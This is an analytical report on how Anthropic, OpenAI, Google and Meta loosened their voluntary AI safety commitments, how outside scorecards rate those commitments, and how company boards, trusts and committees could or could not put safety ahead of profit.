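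Anthropic loosened the promise in stages. In October 2024 it extended the maximum gap between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had pushed teams to test more often at the expense of testing better. That is a reasonable trade if the tests did improve. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes a more important change in the same version. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

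In May 2025, about a week before it launched the first model to need ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Yet the executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers who skipped the footnotes would have thought the commitment was binding.

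### What replaced it

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 | Change |
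|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Pause whenever safeguards aren't ready | Delay highly capable models only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Weaker |
| Comparison with rivals | Rivals' dangerous models are no excuse | Rivals' risks can help justify going ahead, if the board and trustees approve | Weaker |
| Paying for a pause | Plan finances to allow one | No equivalent | Weaker |
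| Safeguards for the next level | Required before training continues | Mostly recommendations for the industry | Weaker |
| Current protection against chemical and biological misuse | Required for ASL-3 models | Kept at the same strength or better, whatever rivals do | Clearer |
| Reports on risk | Publish test results where possible | Publish an overall assessment every three to six months, covering some unreleased models | Stronger |
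| Outside checks | Results go to the board and trustees | Yearly outside check of procedures, and outside review of some risk reports | Stronger |

The trustees in the table belong to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board.

Williams and Freund see the change to Anthropic's promise about stopping as partly a clarification, since the 2024 exception had already made the promise depend on rivals. But they also note that Anthropic reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with looser ones and tightens them if rivals prove careful or if it has a clear lead.

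The default matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. Suppose it faces ten decisions. It can establish that its rivals are careful in two cases and careless in three, but it can't tell in the other five. Under the 2024 wording, it would have to keep the strict safeguards in seven cases, the two careful ones and the five uncertain ones. Under the 2026 wording, it would have to adopt them only in the two careful ones, unless it had a clear lead. Uncertain cases are probably common, because companies guard their safety practices and unreleased models. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to say which case applies.

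The rule for a clear lead is also narrow. It applies only if a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Even then, Anthropic has to delay only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, the rule would seldom require a delay.

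Anthropic also raised its threshold for AI models that can do AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops that threshold, and the next one is much higher: a model that can compress two years of progress into one year. This change weakens the policy, even though Anthropic might address some of the same issues in its risk reports.

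A smaller clause in the 2023 policy is relevant to the dispute over customers' prompts. It called for keeping the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, and allowed customers to hold the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's autumn redesign came close to that plan. But the 2023 policy allowed exceptions only for low-risk uses where safety could be guaranteed, and Anthropic let some customers go without retention before the new system existed. Doing so didn't break any promise then in force, because the February 2026 policy contains no 30-day rule.

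### Anthropic's reasons, and the objections

Anthropic (2026) argues that its old policy partly worked. The company built better filters against chemical and biological misuse because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard. It switched them on in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and rivals soon adopted policies similar to Anthropic's. The company also gives several reasons why it couldn't continue as before.

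Anthropic's most persuasive evidence is that it's hard to tell whether a model has crossed the thresholds, which makes a promise to stop at them hard to keep. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end.

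Anthropic also says that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't do what safety required, and that promise was meant for situations where the safeguards were too difficult.

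The case for the change therefore depends on whether Anthropic would do harm by pausing alone. Anthropic thinks it might, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Few companies name competition as the reason for weakening a safety rule, so this statement is some of the best evidence critics have. It shows that competition led Anthropic to change the rule, which is most of what critics claim, but not that Anthropic wanted money more than safety.

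Anthropic had already considered this problem in 2023, when it knew it had rivals and wrote its footnote specifically to avoid a "race to the bottom". It has since learned that governments would move more slowly than it had hoped. Still, a promise that holds only if governments act in time is much weaker than the one most readers thought Anthropic had made.

Williams and Freund report another justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a good argument for changing the policy, but an uncomfortable one for the company, because accepting it means conceding that the cost of safety could distort the company's judgement of the danger.

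The two researchers at first disliked the new version but later changed their minds. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they note that the company had let people believe the promise was binding, and that it could have added easy commitments in exchange, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

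The critic Zvi Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider such commitments worthless at any company. He asks why anyone else should make this commitment if even Anthropic can't. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

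Second, the critics predicted that companies would keep their promises while that was easy, then weaken them as the harder ones came due. Anthropic's record fits this closely. It met the ASL-3 standard, whose cost it called reasonable, and rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels. A company that was only correcting a badly designed policy might have done the same, but it would have had less need to change the rule about rivals.

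Some of what Anthropic put in place of the promise has worked. Alongside the policy, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build an internal system that could match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, at finding ways past its safeguards. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, expressed only "moderate confidence" of success, and finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A non-binding goal can evidently lead to work getting done, although Anthropic chose this one and graded the result itself.

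The roadmap may also restore some of what the policy lost. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic plans to produce a framework on how fast AI development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The most important thing about the framework will be whether it includes a limit that Anthropic will observe even if other companies do not. Such a limit might not last, since Anthropic lists four further versions of its main policy between April and July 2026.

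### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, now allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards reduce risk less when a dangerous model is already on the market.

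OpenAI's framework now allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. This is a weaker commitment than the first version, which made no such allowance, although the conditions are stricter than critics sometimes suggest. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and OpenAI normally requires an eight. If a rival releases a comparable model with a two, OpenAI could go down to a three and still be more protective than the rival. Only its own judgement about overall risk would stop it. If several companies had the same clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their safeguards.

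Anthropic's 2026 policy also contains a clause that could lead the company to strengthen its safeguards. If a competitor finds a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research, so the framework now covers less. It replaced four risk levels with two, High and Critical, and tied each to a point at which safeguards must be ready. This made the framework clearer, and the new levels were useful in August 2026, when OpenAI had to decide how to treat its Astra model.

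Google changed its commitments earlier and attracted less attention. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it wrote that if a model neared a dangerous ability before the safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold or add other protections. In February 2025 it recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. It argued that such measures do little for society unless everyone applies them, which is nearly the argument Anthropic made a year later. The institute's reviewers concluded that Google had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause.

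Google later expanded its framework, in September 2025, to cover harmful manipulation, models that might resist human control, and risks from models used only inside the company. These changes improve what Google looks for, but they are less specific about what it will do when it finds a problem, or who will decide.

Meta's April 2026 framework is similar. It covers loss of control and explains in more detail how Meta identifies ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But the reviewers found that Meta, too, had weakened its commitment to pausing, and that it had narrowed the risks it counts and did not disclose its thresholds.

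One question about the Race to the Top is whether rivals also copy Anthropic when it loosens a promise. Anthropic broadened its exception for careless competitors in October 2024, Google made its safeguards conditional in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. This order is consistent with copying, but all three companies also faced much the same competitors, which could have led each of them to such a clause independently. Google and OpenAI also acted after a change of government in Washington. They could not have been following Anthropic's better-known retreat, which came later, in February 2026.

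### Google's weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, the day it published the weaker framework, Google also withdrew a 2018 promise not to build certain kinds of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google had made the promise in a set of AI principles, in response to protests by thousands of its employees against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage.

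The 2025 principles have no such list. Google promises instead to use human oversight and due diligence and to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and Manyika explained the new approach in the post about global competition, arguing that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

This change plainly weakens Google's commitment, because the new text doesn't exclude any product in advance. It is less clear that the change shows safety losing priority in the sense this debate usually means. Someone could want democracies to have AI weapons and still want a company to halt training when it can't control its models. But the pledge kept Google out of a whole market, and Google dropped it as that market was growing.

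The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also banned military uses and reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Three attempts to keep score

Several groups have tried to judge the companies' promises more systematically. The earliest promises they scored were the eight that companies made to the White House in 2023, which included testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies that signed. They gave a company a point only where its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

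The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had signed a year after the others, scored 13%. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit only the 17% figure.

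All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse. This difference would fit with companies keeping the promises that help them sell. But the scores are imperfect, because two researchers working separately agreed on only 76% of the initial scores, and a company could protect its model weights very well and score zero for it if it had sensibly chosen not to describe its defences.

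The White House study can't show a decline either, because it covers only one date. It also doesn't show that the promises caused the behaviour, because many companies would have tested their models anyway.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, examined how much the companies had promised in the first place. It scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic scored 80% on the White House promises and 34% here because the study of those promises credited it for taking steps, while SaferAI compared it with industries that have had decades of practice.

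A low score compared with nuclear power may reflect the AI industry's age more than its priorities. The researchers therefore also calculated that a company matching the best performer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So companies could promise far more by copying one another, although nobody has shown what a single company would have to give up to do this on every criterion.

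The gap was widest for governance, where a company could score 75% by copying the best existing practices, but the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. This weakness is revealing because appointing an auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. By contrast, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is partly a hard research problem.

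SaferAI's researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing. The researchers scored the wording rather than the behaviour, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Companies may also have more reason to write vaguely now that California can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

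The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader and more recent. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and plans for extreme risks. They used public evidence and the companies' questionnaire answers, and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade | Compared with winter 2025 |
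|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Same grade, still first |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Down from C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Same grade |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Up from D, sixth to fourth |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Down from D, fourth to seventh |

The institute calls OpenAI's grade a C+ at one point, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C under the rounding the institute seems to use. It gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+, and a B− starts at 2.7, so it evidently rounds down.

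A company's grade in the index can rise while its promises weaken. Meta climbed two places because it had published a fuller framework and run more tests, but the same edition criticized it for retreating on its pledge to pause. Anthropic came first for safety frameworks, with a B−, even though a reviewer blamed its retreat for damaging every company's framework. Both results make sense if the index mostly measures how much of a safety system a company has described, rather than what it would give up for safety.

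Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises a different objection, that the people behind the index aren't neutral. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and its panel includes well-known advocates such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. The institute organised the letter that Musk signed in 2023 and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the index's indicators records whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement.

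Companies also earn credit on another indicator for answering the institute's own questionnaire. xAI had answered it for every earlier edition but not for this one, which probably contributed to its fall. If every indicator had counted equally within its area, those two indicators would have made up a fifth of one of the six areas, or about 3% of the overall grade. That could matter in a close contest, but Meta's lead over xAI is much larger. Reviewers also seriously criticized xAI's conduct, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

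Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers decide which safety controls to add. This objection is partly valid for indicators about filters and monitoring. It is a weaker explanation for Mistral's lack of a published safety framework, because Meta published one when it was releasing its models' weights.

The experts' views could easily have lowered all the grades. Someone who thinks superintelligence may kill everyone will find nearly any company's plan inadequate, while a skeptic might have given Anthropic a B. But the most important finding here, that Anthropic's policy no longer contains the general promise to pause, doesn't depend on the experts' opinions. Anyone can check it by comparing the 2023 and 2026 versions of the policy.

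## Whether boards can put safety ahead of profit

Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the company can go ahead with a risky model partly because its rivals' models are riskier, but only if its board and trustees approve. The policy protects the public only to the extent that the board and trustees are willing and able to refuse.

### What directors owe, and to whom

A board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it makes the company's largest decisions. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the directors of an ordinary company must act for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. Directors can still be careful, because under the business judgment rule a court won't overturn a decision they made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake in the outcome. A board that delayed a model to protect the company's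 reputation would almost certainly be safe in court, even if the delay turned out to be a mistake.

Directors do have to connect their caution to the shareholders' interests in some way. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist because the directors were using it to protect a community-minded culture rather than the value of the shares. Directors have the least freedom when someone offers to buy the whole company for cash. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have broken their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

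Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have duties beyond serving shareholders. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists, without ranking them, three things its directors must balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's public purpose, which is to build and run advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

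Suppose that delaying a model's release by three months would cost a company $500 million and prevent an expected $2 billion of harm, of which the company would have to pay $200 million. An ordinary board that looked only at these numbers would release the model, because waiting would leave shareholders $300 million worse off. It could wait if it honestly believed that an early release would damage the company's reputation enough to make up the difference. A public benefit corporation's board can count the full $2 billion, so it can wait without relying on reputational damage. But it can also release the model, perhaps because it expects the model to speed up medical research. The law requires the directors to consider the harm but lets them decide how much weight to give it.

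Companies that expect AI to cure diseases can easily count speed as a public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity" and might not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Boards also have little precedent to guide them, because the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. Balancing profit and public benefit badly also does less damage at an eyewear company than at an AI company.

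### Who can take the directors to court

Someone harmed by a public benefit corporation can't sue its directors for balancing interests badly. Delaware law reserves that suit for shareholders, who must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A 2% stake in Anthropic would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the company's listing. Many funds and some wealthy individuals could meet the $2 million threshold.

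Such a shareholder would probably still lose. Directors meet their duty to balance if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. A board that read two conflicting safety reports, debated them for an afternoon and then released the model would meet that standard. Even directors who breached the duty would seldom have to pay damages, because a failure to balance doesn't by itself count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

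Shareholders also have little reason to bring the case. If a fund with $2 million of shares sues to stop a launch that would raise the share price by 1%, winning costs it $20,000 plus lawyers' fees, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A fund that thinks the board is too careful has a better financial reason to sue, but it faces the same standard, which is generous to directors. Public benefit law is therefore more useful to directors who already want to be careful than to outsiders trying to pressure them.

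Shareholders have had more success with directors' duty of oversight, which applies at ordinary companies too. Delaware courts have let suits proceed against directors who allegedly made no serious effort to oversee a danger central to the business. These include suits against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people, and against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes. Directors of an AI company who never asked about dangerous abilities could face a similar suit. But these suits came after people had died, and directors can usually protect themselves by setting up a committee and reading its reports.

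### Who elects Anthropic's board

Outsiders can rarely force directors to be careful, so who chooses the directors matters more. Anthropic divided the power to choose them among several classes of shares when it went public (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
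| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including on directors the trust doesn't pick | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
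| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |

People who buy the public shares therefore can't vote out a board they think is too cautious. This protection is new. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and the company still needed its shareholders to approve the change. But founders often want this kind of control for reasons unrelated to safety. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares.

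Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would hurt the founders, who own about 240 million Class A shares each. Axios predicted in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, each founder's holding would be worth roughly $21 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave about $4 billion each. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, including about $400 million they meant to keep.

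The trustees would lose nothing, because Anthropic requires them to have no financial interest in the company. Four of the five seats are filled. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They have plenty of experience running or advising institutions, but none became known for work on AI alignment. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

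*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, reports that the company picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Trustees can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company can refuse if, for example, providing it would take clearly excessive effort. They also get advance notice of certain important board decisions. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, called relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

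### The seventh seat

The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a seat it can't fill alone. Ortutay explains that the trustees directly elect three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

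If the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release, but the chief executive and the three directors whom the founders elected want to release it, the trustees can't order a halt. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If their own three directors won't object to the release, the trustees can replace them with people who will. The board is then split three against three, and the seventh director decides. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees can't replace that director unless the nominating committee agrees.

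The founders can't install a friend in the seat either, since only the trust can nominate someone. But they don't need to if the current director agrees with them, or if the seat is empty and they win ties. Something close to the second case had already happened before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive could break a tie. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a plan under which the trust would elect a majority by late 2024. Nearly two years after that date, the trust had chosen only half of the serving directors.

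The founders have a say over the seventh seat partly because of a side effect of the trust's power to elect most directors. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to oversee a listed company's nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL reports that the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, and that Anthropic used it to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. That committee can block one of the trust's choices.

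Anthropic's arrangement gives directors real protection from investors who want faster profits, but much less from the founders if they want to go faster. This weakness matters because Anthropic's leaders also face commercial pressure from competition with OpenAI and the need to pay for computing power.

### Overruling the trust

Anthropic's lawyers gave stockholders a way to override the trustees from the start. Morley and colleagues wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and called this "a kind of failsafe". The required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. The company's certificate of incorporation contained no such override when loops read it in October, and it required the trust's consent to convert the trust's special share into ordinary shares. loops inferred that the override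 must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, concluded that the founders can do so if the employees join them. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E shares, which give employees votes on a few matters but no money. Outside investors probably can no longer overrule the trust alone. Their Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, so without the founders they would fall short of even a majority on any question decided by that vote.

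This helps safety if investors are the main threat to it, since they could have used the old override to punish trustees for an expensive delay. The new override would matter if trustees wanted to stop and the people building the models wanted to continue. The founders would at least have to persuade staff before using it. Zarkesh's account of Anthropic suggests that many staff think keeping the company ahead does good, so they might well side with the founders. But they might also refuse, and several have quit over safety.

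The founders' special share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The remaining directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so that new investors couldn't replace them all at once. The trust's share has no expiry date, and its influence should grow when the founders leave, which Anthropic doesn't expect to happen for years.

### Four days at OpenAI

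OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a board can struggle to use even undisputed legal power. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor, which had offered to hire them. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

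The employees wanted Altman back partly because many of them sincerely thought the board had behaved badly, but they also had money at stake. OpenAI had been planning a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if most of the staff quit.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, led to the dismissal. The directors weren't trying to stop a dangerous model, so people who cite the episode as proof that profit defeated safety are claiming too much. The directors explained themselves poorly, and more of the staff might have backed them if they had pointed to a specific model and danger. But Altman's return shows that employees and a large investor could reverse a decision that the board had the legal right to make. A board that wanted to halt a valuable model would have to expect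 the same reaction, and would need the staff to keep working afterwards.

A board would also need to know about a model before its launch, because no voting arrangement helps directors who find out afterward. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

### What the foundation can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. California's attorney general negotiated a memorandum that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can also halt the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

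The OpenAI committee's power to stop a model is clearer than any such power at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether to release a model, but the committee can overrule that decision. Frazier said he hadn't seen "any explicit mandate" in Anthropic's prospectus for executives to leave the decision on a risky release to the board. OpenAI's committee can also act faster than Anthropic's trustees, who have to change the directors first.

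However, Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

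The foundation also has a financial interest. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors could sincerely believe that a profitable launch would help the foundation's charitable work, and a director who wanted the launch for other reasons could give this as a respectable justification.

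OpenAI has slightly reduced the overlap between the boards. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. An alignment researcher joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Delaware's attorney general had asked that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the commercial board. The September appointment came about a month before that deadline, so OpenAI may have made it more to meet the agreement than because its views had changed.

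The public can enforce OpenAI's purpose through state officials, a route that Anthropic's structure lacks. An attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf and doesn't need to own shares or expect to gain from winning a case. The 2025 settlement's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions is also stricter than the usual duty to balance the mission against other interests. But a settlement can change. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify it. If OpenAI asked them to reduce the committee's power over releases, critics would have some of their strongest evidence yet.

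### Companies with no public purpose in their charters

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are ordinary corporations. The business judgment rule gives their directors wide discretion, but they don't have to consider harm that doesn't affect shareholders. A Delaware court confirmed this in 2024. A Meta shareholder had argued that the company's directors should consider the damage it does to the wider economy, because most of its investors also own shares in hundreds of other companies. The judge dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to investors as shareholders of that one company. Meta's directors would therefore have to consider an AI accident that hurt every other business in an investor's pension fund only to the extent that it hurt Meta.

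These boards usually oversee AI through committees that have many other duties. Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI. In 2024, the investment firm Trillium proposed that Alphabet's board add AI to the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee, but shareholders rejected the proposal. A committee with AI in its charter can demand reports and question managers. These powers are useful but much weaker than the power to halt a release.

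Shareholders have voted on several other proposals about AI. In 2023 and 2024, investors asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation made with AI. At Amazon, a trade union federation proposed a new board committee on AI and human rights.

| Company | Vote | Proposal | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% |
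| Meta | May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 17% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 18% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Board committee on AI | 10% |

Meta's figure is low partly because of who holds the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of them, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). A proposal he opposes can therefore get at most 39.4%, and 17% of all votes would be about 43% of the votes he doesn't control. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, so the weak support at those two companies is better evidence of what ordinary investors want.

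Even so, these votes are weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to the risks that worry Bengio or Hubinger. They concerned misinformation and human rights, and nobody asked shareholders to accept a delay or a loss of revenue. They also took place before AI models had broken into other companies' networks. An investor who thought a report on misinformation was unnecessary in 2024 might be more concerned about a model that can break into networks.

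Founder control can favor either safety or profit. Zuckerberg could hold back a Meta model for a year without shareholders being able to remove him, or release one over the objections of every other investor. Anthropic differs legally from Meta here mainly in having trustees who can elect directors and a public purpose that the directors must weigh.

### Powers and their use

No board at any of these companies is publicly known to have blocked a major model that its chief executive wanted to release. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the known objections came from its own researchers, though the safety committee may have been involved privately. Aprill, quoted by Stokel-Walker, says it is hard to know how well a company is governed because these companies are "not required to make very much public".

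Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, goes further. She compares Google's owner Alphabet, a conventional company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest" despite their different structures. That is too sweeping for 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work at some disadvantage to themselves. Her claim is harder to dismiss if it means that a company's structure makes little difference. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back despite having different legal arrangements, and Google and Anthropic both weakened their promises to pause, Google a year earlier. A special board isn't needed to explain these decisions, because executives at an ordinary company could have made them if they were worried enough or had just been embarrassed by an accident.

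A special board would matter most when the directors were worried and the executives weren't. Such a disagreement could start in Anthropic's safety and risk committee. In October it had two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. Narasimhan's experience is useful because drug companies can spend years and a great deal of money on a drug, then abandon it when a trial goes badly. But drug companies also have a regulator who can refuse approval. If Narasimhan and Liddell wanted to stop a model and the chief executive didn't, they would need two more votes.

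## What companies do when safety costs time or money

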